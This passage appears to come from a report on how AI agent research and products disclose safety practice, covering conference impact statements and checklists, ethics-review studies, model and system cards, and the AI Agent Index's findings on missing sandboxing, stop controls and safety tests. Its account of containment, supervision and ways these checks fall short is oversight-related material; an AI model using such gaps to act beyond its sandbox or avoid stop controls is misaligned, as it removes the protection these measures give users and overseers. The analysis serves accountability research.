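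Xue and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of their tasks, whereas developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. The gap comes from WebVoyager's easier tasks and more generous grading, not from live testing, since both benchmarks use live websites. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Xue and colleagues' benchmark.

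Responsible researchers remove the most dangerous parts of a live test. They exclude logins, stop the agent before it places an order and avoid sites with bot protection. These are good decisions, but the test then includes realistic pop-ups and page layouts without the risks of spending money or writing to strangers. A clean record in such a test is weak evidence that an agent with a stored card is safe. Researchers may learn more about that risk from a self-hosted shop where the agent can complete the purchase, even though the shop is fake.

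An open-ended study on the live web can reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can then recreate the situation on a copy of the site and run it a thousand times to measure how common the failure is. This would not work on the live site, because its operator would not tolerate that many runs and the site could change between them.

A middle course is to test on real infrastructure with people who have agreed to take part. The decoy websites in the bot detection study described earlier are one example. A team could also have its agent email recipients who have consented, or buy from a shop that a colleague runs. Tests like these can't capture how people react when they don't know they are dealing with an experiment. Some questions about agents depend on that reaction, and a team studying them needs an ethics review before the first run.

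## Impact statements and conference checklists

Machine learning conferences ask about harm only after the paper is finished and the agent has run, whereas university ethics boards review a study before it starts. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and since 2020 three of the largest in machine learning, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have tried impact statements, checklists and ethics reviews.

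The large studies of impact statements and checklists cover machine learning papers in general. Few of those papers involve an agent with a browser or an email account, so applying the findings to agent papers requires inference.

### The statement NeurIPS required in 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS told authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

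The NeurIPS rules were unclear about how a bad impact statement would affect a paper's chances of acceptance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely for its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. It isn't clear whether the four were rejected on ethical grounds alone.

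Prunkl and colleagues compare the NeurIPS requirement with university institutional review boards (IRBs). An IRB looks mainly at the direct effects of research on its participants, whereas NeurIPS asked about everything that might follow from the work. The difference matters for agent papers because supervision and containment concern harm during the experiment. A team could write a thoughtful statement about job losses and automated spam without mentioning that its agent ran unsupervised on a real shopping site for a weekend.

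One of their examples shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the request. A British research funder asked nanoscientists to list their projects' risks in a register. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Prunkl and colleagues present this as a shortcoming, and it may have been one for nanotechnology. But a list of laboratory safety risks would be close to what readers of agent papers are missing.

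### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest statements were "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

They classed 185 statements (10%) as opting out, including 45 of the 74 that were ambiguous. Depending on how the ambiguous statements are classed, the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 11%. Opting out was much more common in theory papers (25%) than in applications papers (2%). Agent papers are closer to applications, so most of their authors would probably not opt out.

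Authors also wrote more about benefits than about harms. On average, each statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy, since an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit without using a positive word.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were, which word counts don't measure. One paper worked through what its method would mean for parole decisions. Others named a broad field without explaining how their work would affect it, or wrote that the consequences depended on the application. One paper on reinforcement learning listed its benefits, then added that any such method could have military uses and that "Our work is no exception". This caveat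 applies to so many papers that it gives readers almost no information about this one.

They did not count how many statements were specific, but some of their other counts bear on it:

- 64.3% mentioned who might be affected, sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare.
- 20.7% recommended some way to make the use of AI safer or more effective.
- 24% indicated who should act on a recommendation, and 7.3% made recommendations without indicating who should act.
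- 10.3% mentioned when the effects might arrive, usually no more precisely than "immediate" or "long-term".

The recommendations were mostly for other people, such as advice that practitioners check that a model's assumptions hold. A few authors suggested that people check a system's outputs, for example in personalised medicine. These suggestions concern future supervision and don't establish whether anyone checked the outputs during the research. The energy used to train models is the closest of the themes that Nanayakkara and colleagues describe to harm caused by the experiments themselves.

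### Why NeurIPS moved to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate impact statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the conference's programme chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) wrote that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in discussing it. The checklist combined societal impact with reproducibility, limitations and research ethics. The chairs put it in the paper template so that authors would see it while writing, and framed most questions around transparency, such as "Did you describe the limitations of your work?"

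Under this framing, an honest "no" is a legitimate answer, and the chairs told reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harm. It also means a "yes" often confirms only that the paper discusses an issue, so an author who fully describes a serious limitation but does nothing about it can truthfully answer "yes".

Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Authors could fill the extra page with anything, so a paragraph about risks took space they could have used for another table of results.

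After that, far fewer papers discussed their impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 32.9%. To check what the search had missed, they read 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion of impact. By the formula given earlier for clean trials, zero in 12 is compatible with up to 22% of those other papers having a statement, so the true share across all the 2021 papers could be as high as 48%. Even 48% would be a steep fall from the year when every published paper had to include a statement.

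### Who takes responsibility

Liu and colleagues coded a random sample of 231 statements from 2021 for how authors treated responsibility for harm. Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in only 26 statements (11%) and had put one into practice in five (2.2%). They attributed possible harm to malicious users in 33 statements and warned about using the work outside its intended setting in 41. Others left the problem to practitioners, their whole subfield or future work.

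Researchers who publish a new clustering algorithm can reasonably say that they don't control who uses it. If researchers who build agents follow the same habit, they will write about people who may misuse the agent and leave out their own experiments, the one occasion when they were in charge of it.

Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Ethics reviewers comment only after an ordinary reviewer has flagged a paper. The ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing it in six. They recommended identifying or discussing a problem in 51% of reviews and reducing one in 27%. Nobody checked before acceptance that authors had made the changes, unless acceptance was conditional. The review figures exclude 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are not public, and those papers may have included the most serious cases.

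More text can still help. One paper that used data from monkeys stated that the data complied with a protocol approved by local authorities. The ethics reviewer found this insufficient and asked for details of the protocol, which would move the disclosure from *mentioned* to *specified* on the disclosure scale. A reviewer could make the same request about "under human supervision". But the conference's rules already called for documentation of research on human subjects, and ethics reviewers sometimes cited the checklist when they asked for it, whereas a reviewer has no such rule to cite when asking who watched an agent.

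### After a flag: 446 resubmissions

Reviewers can press authors while a paper is under review, but they lose much of that influence once the conference rejects it. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what authors did after rejection. It used ICLR because the conference publishes all submissions and their reviews, including those of rejected papers.

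The researchers collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 submissions that a reviewer had flagged for ethics. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors before resubmitting, so the researchers searched a database of publications for likely matches, read 601 pairs by hand and kept 446 that were clearly the same project. For each pair, they found the original concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

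| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical: limitations, claims or discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures, such as consent, access or oversight | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83%), authors did not change the methods or procedures behind the concern. In the other 76 (17%), the changes included new safety evaluations, IRB review and the removal of information that identified people.

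To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but those concessions were missing from later versions of the papers. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The researchers also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers", and another reported rewriting the introduction and abstract while leaving the methods and results essentially unchanged.

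The study's limits could bias its results in different directions. Its 446 papers are only 24% of those rejected or withdrawn. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which may be the largest change, and authors whose flagged papers ICLR accepted, who may have made changes before publication. It has no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some of the 76 changes might have happened anyway. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to calibrate their labels, but the study doesn't report how often they agreed. It also doesn't count how many flags were justified, and an author who ignores a mistaken objection has done nothing wrong. The three interviews can illustrate motives but are too few to show how common those motives are.

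Nishi and colleagues study whether ethics review changes research, so they regard rhetorical changes as falling short. But a change of wording can help a reader who wants to know how a team supervised its agent, if the new wording is true. If somebody watched every run and the first version didn't say so, adding two sentences fixes the omission without any change of method.

Their main recommendation is that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that new reviewers know about them. They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change the experiments. For agents, the earlier review would probably help more, since disclosing a flag cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent.

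### What the conferences ask in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions and allows them to discuss societal harm anywhere in the paper. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. Answering "no" is typically not a reason for rejection. Reviewers can still flag a paper. Ethics reviewers can comment on it but not reject it, and the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

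ICML still uses an impact statement, which doesn't count toward its eight-page limit. According to ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with their methods, methodology, application or data. They need not comprehensively address speculative uses of general-purpose methods. This division suits agent papers fairly well. A team with a new planning method may leave out distant misuse, but if it runs its agent on live websites, that is part of its methodology and any risk from it is direct. ICML also lets reviewers flag legal compliance problems, and its examples include "terms of use". The guidance doesn't mention supervision or containment, though, so authors have to work out for themselves how it applies to them.

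The NeurIPS questions are more detailed. The table shows what an agent paper would disclose if its authors answered each one carefully.

| Checklist question | Supervision | Containment | Live-web tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | No | No | No |
| 2. Limitations | If it weakens the results | If it weakens the results | Probably, since sites change |
| 3. Theory and proofs | No | No | No |
| 4. Reproducibility | If people's interventions affected the score | Partly, through the set-up | Probably, which sites and when |
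| 5. Data and code | No | If the code includes the sandbox | Partly |
| 6. Experimental details | If people's interventions affected the score | Partly | Probably |
| 7. Statistical significance | No | No | No |
| 8. Computing resources | No | No | No |
| 9. Code of ethics | No | No | If the agent dealt with people |
| 10. Broader impacts | In future use only | In future use only | In future use only |
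| 11. Safeguards | For released models or data only | For released models or data only | No |
| 12. Licences | No | No | Terms of service, for scraped data |
| 13. New assets | No | If the team releases the environment | If it releases copied content |
| 14. Crowdsourcing and human subjects | Instructions to hired observers | No | If the authors count outsiders as subjects |
| 15. IRB approval | No | No | If the authors count outsiders as subjects |
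| 16. Use of language models | If a model watches the agent | No | No |

None of the 16 checklist questions directly addresses who watched the agent, whether that person could stop it, or what it could reach. Question 11, which has the most relevant name, covers safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. A team that releases no models or data can answer "not applicable" even if its agent had access to a working credit card.

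Some of the most useful details about testing and supervision could come from checklist questions on other topics. In the guidelines to question 8, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example in preliminary or failed runs. The checklist has no more direct question about pilot runs. Question 14 requires authors to provide the full instructions they gave to paid crowdworkers, but it doesn't apply to authors who watch their own runs. For hired observers, the instructions would show what they were told to look for, which the account of Magentic-One leaves out.

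The NeurIPS code of ethics has a similar gap. Its section on harm caused by the research process covers human participants and data, but not damage to other people's computers or accounts. Its security item is about applications deployed in the real world. One clause does apply to some agent experiments. It requires authors to follow their institution's procedures when "a technical system" interacts directly with human participants, which arguably includes an agent emailing a stranger, if the stranger counts as a participant.

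A team whose agent had set off a campus security alert during set-up could probably complete all 16 answers truthfully without mentioning it.

### One email agent's answers

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) studies whether email assistants do less work when a user phrases the same request differently. Its completed NeurIPS checklist is one example of how researchers can fill in the form for an agent paper, but it may not be typical.

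The experiments carried little risk to outsiders. One benchmark has the system answer questions from an archive of emails, and the other two test agents that call tools. In one of these, WorkBench, the agent works in a sandbox, and a grader compares the final state of the sandbox's database with the correct one. When requests were phrased indirectly, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell by 22.4 points on one agent benchmark and 10.7 on the other, mainly because it left out required actions.

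The paper answers "not applicable" on the checklist's safeguards question because it releases no high-risk model, dataset or system. It answers "yes" on the code of ethics, explaining that the work uses benchmark datasets and synthetic requests and involves no harmful interventions. It also answers "not applicable" on human subjects and "no" on open code. These answers seem reasonable, and the "no" is the kind of candid answer the checklist's designers wanted.

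The checklist answers still contain very little about safety, and a reader learns more from the experiments. WorkBench describes its sandbox and the 26 tools the agent could use, and it reports how often the agent left an unwanted change in the sandbox. That is effectively a safety measurement, though the paper doesn't label it as one and the checklist didn't require it.

One "yes" answer also has a justification that covers only half the question. NeurIPS asks whether authors credit the creators of existing data and software *and* state the licences and terms of use. The justification is that the paper identifies these assets and cites their sources, with no mention of licences. The paper may state the licences elsewhere. This gap hardly matters for a study on public benchmarks, but a similar one about the terms of service of a live website would matter more.

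### A language model as checklist assistant

Checking thousands of checklist answers by hand is a lot of work for volunteers. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an assistant built on GPT-4 that compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors volunteered 234 papers for the test. Reviewers did not see the results.

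More than 70% of authors who answered a survey afterwards found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or checklist. But the survey had only 78 responses, all from people who had chosen to use the tool. The most common complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52 comments) and excessive strictness (14 of 52). When authors resubmitted a paper to the assistant, their justifications were usually much longer than before.

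Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest author could fool the assistant, and found that it was significantly more lenient when AI had rewritten the justifications with fabricated content. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes and detect more contradictions. But it would still have only the manuscript and the authors' answers to work from. It could detect that a paper reports human supervision in one place and unattended overnight runs in another, but if the paper gave the same false account in both places, the assistant would have nothing to check it against.

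### Reflection or form-filling

The best argument for impact statements is that they make researchers think about harm when they otherwise wouldn't. Three-quarters of theory papers in 2020 included at least some discussion of impact, although researchers could have opted out in one sentence. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of researchers in which some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking more than the statement itself. In the same survey, 16% of respondents had asked others for help. Ashurst and colleagues also caution that 2020 was a poor test of what statements could achieve, because it was the first year and there was little guidance and few examples.

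Studies that compare texts may also miss some of the benefit. For example, a researcher who thinks about what could go wrong may close a network connection and never mention it in the paper.

Some evidence suggests that these forms reward authors for filling them in rather than for what they write. In the same survey, the vast majority of respondents spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Conferences did not set a standard of quality, ethics reviewers mostly asked for more text, and authors dropped concessions that reviewers had wanted once review was over. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that ethics could become a box-ticking exercise and that readers might feel a false sense of security.

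For agent papers, the second case looks stronger, because teams complete a statement or checklist too late for it to affect the runs it might describe. By then, they have already decided who would watch the agent and what it could access. The form can at most prompt them to report those decisions, though they can learn from it for their next project.

Authors seem to report information when a form specifically calls for it. Every NeurIPS paper had an impact statement in the year the conference required one, and probably fewer than half did the year after. This suggests that many authors would state who supervised their agent if a conference asked, and several researchers have proposed adding fields for this to agent papers. A required answer could still be vague or untrue, but a blank would show that authors had left out something they were asked for. Today, an agent paper may omit supervision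 simply because nobody asked its authors about it.

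## Model cards, system cards and the AI Agent Index

Conference checklists apply to papers, but developers who release a model or product usually document it separately, in a model card or system card. Model cards have standard headings, so readers can see which sections a developer skipped, and researchers can count these omissions across thousands of cards.

### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model they release. The proposal responded to failures that people discovered only after models were in use, such as commercial face analysis systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women. The paper recommended reporting performance separately for different groups and for combinations of groups. A smile detector might work well for women on average and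 for older people on average, yet fail for older women.

The proposed card has nine sections:

1. Model details
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope
3. Factors, such as demographic groups or lighting, that may affect performance
4. Metrics
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

None of these sections covers the tools the model can use, its permissions or who can stop it. In 2018 there was little reason to include this information. The two sample cards describe a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Each returns a score, and a person or another program takes any action. Mitchell and colleagues invite developers to adapt the list, so a developer could add a section on permissions, or write "not for use with a live email account" under out-of-scope uses.

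### Which sections developers skip

Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, recommends standard sections for the model cards on its site. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories there as of October 2022. They found that 32,111 had a card, which is about 43%, although the paper gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used a keyword search to identify which sections each card contained.

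| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they trained the model but not how well it works or where it fails. A keyword search can miss evaluations under unusual headings, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. But the sections that do exist may contain little. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not for production use.

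The environmental figures suggest that automation can help get a section filled in. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 appear to have text from tools that build a model and write part of its card. Without those, only 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total, would have had one. An agent's harness could also automatically export some of the facts that readers want about containment, such as the list of tools and the network settings, because it already stores them.

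Writing a model card doesn't take long. In one study, a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were sparse or missing, averaging 40 minutes per card. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. For an agent, the 40 minutes would cover only the writing, and a developer who never tested the agent would have no safety results to report.

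These cards predate most current agents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can make sense of what the model does. The study that reported 15.4% for evaluation chose and graded its cards differently, and the gap between the two evaluation figures is too large to read as progress.

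### Why a model's card can be silent about the agent

System cards come mainly from large developers. They focus on safety tests and safeguards and are much longer than model cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has more than 200 pages. Many system cards are about a model, although the word "system" suggests that they cover everything around it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduces Claude Opus 5 as "the latest large language model from Anthropic".

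One reason for the gap is that different companies may build the model and the agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, offers agents called Breeze that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the harness, and its customers decide what triggers an agent and whether its actions need approval. Actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without it. When OpenAI writes the model's card, it doesn't know what HubSpot's customers will choose.

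Even within one company, some safeguards belong to a product and not to the model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this, and with some child safety problems, by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions) on its chat site, claude.ai. A developer who builds an agent on the same model with different instructions would not automatically get that change.

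A system card for a coding model can include results from a different kind of use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the model does about as well as GPT-5.2-Thinking at avoiding disallowed content in conversation, but also notes that the model is not intended for conversational use. The comparison is informative, but it doesn't cover what Codex users mostly want to know, which is how the model will affect their files.

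Leon Staufer, who led the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model". The Index was an attempt to document the agents themselves.

### Building the 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products, which they found by asking AI research tools and checked against existing lists. A product had to meet three sets of criteria:

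- *Agency, all four required.* The agent does most of its work independently, can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, can change things as well as read them, and can handle varied tasks.
- *Impact, any one required.* The product attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belongs to one of several lists of significant AI companies.
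- *Practicality, all three required.* The product is open to the public, works without software engineering skills, and is general-purpose.

Thirty products met the Index's inclusion criteria: 12 chat applications with tools, 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses build agents, and five browser agents. Microsoft's Magentic-UI was a candidate but was not included. The Index therefore provides evidence about popular commercial products, but little direct evidence about agents that exist mainly in papers.

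The AI Agent Index records 45 fields for each of 30 products, or 1,350 in all, including release date and sandboxing. Seven researchers annotated the products, each taking particular fields across all 30 so that the same person could apply one standard to every entry. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. GPT-5.2 then searched the web for possible errors, and people checked its suggestions.

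The AI Agent Index uses only public sources, such as documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. Its team sometimes opened an account to look at a product's interface, but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. On 12 December 2025 the team emailed the companies a draft and invited corrections by 11 January 2026, a period that included the Christmas holidays. About 23% of the companies replied in some form, and the team received substantive comments for only four of the 30 products.

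### What the Index found

The annotators found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty, compared with 92 of 1,110 (about 8%) in the other categories. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat applications at 44%.

| Information about the product | Products with it, of 30 |
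|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Sandboxing or isolation in a virtual machine | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| An agent-specific system card | 4 |
| Third-party testing | 3 |

Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. The annotators found no information on third-party testing for 23 products. The other seven had some information, but Staufer and colleagues count third-party testing as documented for only three. Claude Code seems to be one of the remaining four. Its entry on third-party testing cites results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company, but it is unclear who ran the test.

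Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx Orchestrate and n8n's agent builder act autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. If one agent is sending wrong invoices, stopping every agent would also interrupt those answering customers.

A filled field can contain very little information. Claude Code's entry describes a sandbox that limits file and network access, but at the time of the Index users had to turn it on with a command. HubSpot names the firm that tested its security but gives no methods or results. Many of the filled fields would rate *mentioned* on the five-step scale, so the table probably overstates how much a reader could check.

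In another respect, the headline number overstates how much safety information is missing. The eight safety fields include benchmark performance, which mostly concerns capability, and known incidents. A product with no known incidents gets "None found" in that field, which counts as missing information. Claude Code was the only product with all eight fields filled, partly because attackers had used it in a cyber espionage campaign. Nine products have reported benchmark results and eight have known incidents or reported security concerns, so these two fields account for at most 43 of the 135 blanks. Without them, at least 92 of the remaining 180 fields, or 51%, are still empty.

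The numbers also changed between versions. When the University of Cambridge announced the Index on 20 February 2026, it reported 198 empty fields and ranked browser agents worst on safety, at 64% against 63% for enterprise platforms. The current paper has more empty fields and ranks enterprise platforms worst. The order of the two types is therefore unsettled, especially since there are only five browser agents.

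According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents it covers have frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those 13 have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself.

### Two dedicated cards or four

The paper lists four products with agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But a case study in the paper describes ChatGPT Agent as "one of two systems" with a dedicated card, alongside Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

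The sample entry for Claude Code may explain why the counts differ. For both the risks evaluated and the results, it cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model. The higher count apparently includes model cards with a section on agents, while the lower count apparently includes only documents about an agent product. Both counts are defensible, but they measure different things. A section on how a model handles misuse in agentic settings is useful to someone choosing a model, but it doesn't necessarily describe the permissions, memory and stop controls of Claude Code as a customer uses it.

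The higher count is also hard to reconcile with the Index's own rules. Annotators had instructions not to count evaluations of a model alone "unless properly contextualized", and the paper doesn't explain how much context was enough. On a strict reading, 28 of the 30 products had no dedicated card at the end of 2025.

### The first Index

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 systems, with 33 fields for each. Public information was available on safety policies for 13 systems, on internal safety evaluations for five and on external evaluations for six. Developers released documentation and code much more often, for 47 and 33 systems respectively.

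Five products disclosed internal safety test results in both editions of the AI Agent Index. The share rose from 7.5% (five of 67) to 16.7% (five of 30), but most of the apparent improvement comes from the smaller denominator. The second edition mainly kept widely used products from large developers, which were already the most likely to publish safety tests in the first edition.

The two editions also differ in which systems they cover. Academic projects made up 18 of the 67 systems in the first edition, and the second leaves out agents that only write code. Casper and colleagues excluded IBM's WatsonX from the first edition because they judged it no more agentic than a chatbot, but watsonx Orchestrate qualified a year later. Only nine fields carried over unchanged. The developers' response rates, 36% for the first edition and 23% for the second, are hard to compare because academic groups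 answered the first survey unusually often.

Both editions of the AI Agent Index support the limited conclusion that developers publish more about what their agents can do than about how they tested them for harm. The editions can't show whether that gap grew or shrank.

### IBM's objection

IBM told the technology news site ZDNET that the AI Agent Index had missed its public documentation. The Index's entry for watsonx Orchestrate still shows "None found" for six of the eight safety fields, including sandboxing, safety results and third-party testing. The other two fields contain a company-wide page for reporting vulnerabilities and a quotation from IBM about automatic guardrails.

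The Index's method can handle this objection fairly well. IBM would have to point to a document that covers this product and was public by 31 December 2025. The Index archives its sources and accepts corrections, so anyone could compare the document with the entry. IBM also had the chance to correct the draft before publication, but the researchers promised to keep that correspondence confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether IBM took that chance.

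The method can't establish what IBM does without publishing it or guarantee that the search was thorough. "None found" isn't a claim about unpublished practices. Some notes in IBM's entry are visibly tentative. On stopping the agent, the annotator wrote that there "doesn't seem to be an option" once it starts running, and the note on usage monitoring rests on an assumption that the feature exists somewhere in IBM's software. The first note is apparently why the paper names IBM's product as one of four without a documented stop control, though the paper's wording sounds much firmer than the note.

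If IBM is right about all six blank fields, the number of empty safety fields would fall from 135 to 129 of 240, or 54%. The share would drop below half only if at least 16 fields were wrongly left blank. A single company's complaint therefore doesn't change the Index's overall result, though it may change an individual entry. The annotators may also have missed documents for many enterprise platforms in the same way, which would be more worrying because those platforms have the most blanks.

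A different index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in its three editions so far. The average for the 13 companies was 41. The index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, evaluations and use.

Both results can be right, since one concerns a model and the other an agent product, and the methods differed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asked companies to prepare their own reports and found that those which did so scored considerably higher. Staufer and colleagues searched for information themselves, then asked companies for corrections. The first method favours companies willing to assemble their own evidence, while the second is closer to what a customer would experience when looking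 for a safety document.

The average score for model transparency fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes in the measure, since the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators and it raised the standard for several. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped reporting how much computing power it used for training.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose some tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to understand or repeat them. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. Documentation for agents is probably not much better, since even models, which have had standard cards since 2018, are documented in so little detail.

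### Reading system cards from 2026

System cards contain more information about agents than they did when the first Index came out. They still need to be read as closely as papers, because one card can disclose much more detail for some claims than for others. The table grades individual statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, including two from 2025 for comparison.

| Statement | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|
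| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026: agents are meant to run in isolated, secure environments | Containment | *Mentioned* |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025: named isolation methods on Mac and Linux; network off by default | Containment | *Specified* |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025: users can approve commands outside the sandbox | Supervision | *Specified* |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026: safety scores for coding and computer use fall between those of two earlier models | Safety testing | Between *mentioned* and *specified* |
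| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026: extra safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity | Safeguards on the model | *Mentioned* |

#### Containment

The GPT-5.3-Codex card covers containment under its own heading, "Agent sandbox", which is better than having no such heading. The section opens by stating how OpenAI intends agents to run. This statement is hard to disprove, because it would still be true if a user removed the sandbox.

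The earlier card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more exact. In it, OpenAI explains that Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default on Mac and Linux computers, and names the operating system features that enforce the sandbox. A reader with one of these computers could test whether the network is off. The card also describes the Windows version as experimental, which helps users who might otherwise assume that every platform has the same protection.

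#### Supervision

The same passage allows an exception when the model can't run a command successfully inside the sandbox. The user can then approve running it outside with full access. Containment now depends on the user's supervision, which is subject to the fatigue and poor understanding described earlier. The description "sandboxed by default" is accurate, but the sandbox may not stop a harmful command if the user approves every request.

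The customer does this supervision after release, so it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI was watching when the company tested the agent.

#### Safety tests and the harness

In the June card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's resistance to attacks when working as an agent is broadly comparable to that of two earlier models, and applies this result to Fable 5 "by extension". Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so the inference is reasonable for behaviour that comes from the model but weaker for behaviour that depends on the safeguards.

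Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar design. It covers one model in two configurations and names the extra safeguards on Fable, which is more precise than describing the model as having a single level of safety. The configurations differ in what the model will help with, not in what an agent can access, so a company that puts Fable 5.1 in a harness with access to its payroll still has to document that access itself.

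#### Live testing

Readers can easily mistake a description of live use for evidence of live testing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. This list covers what the product can reach when a customer uses it, but doesn't establish whether OpenAI ran a particular safety test on live websites, on copies, or with invented tool outputs. Checking the limit on network access would also require a list of permitted addresses.

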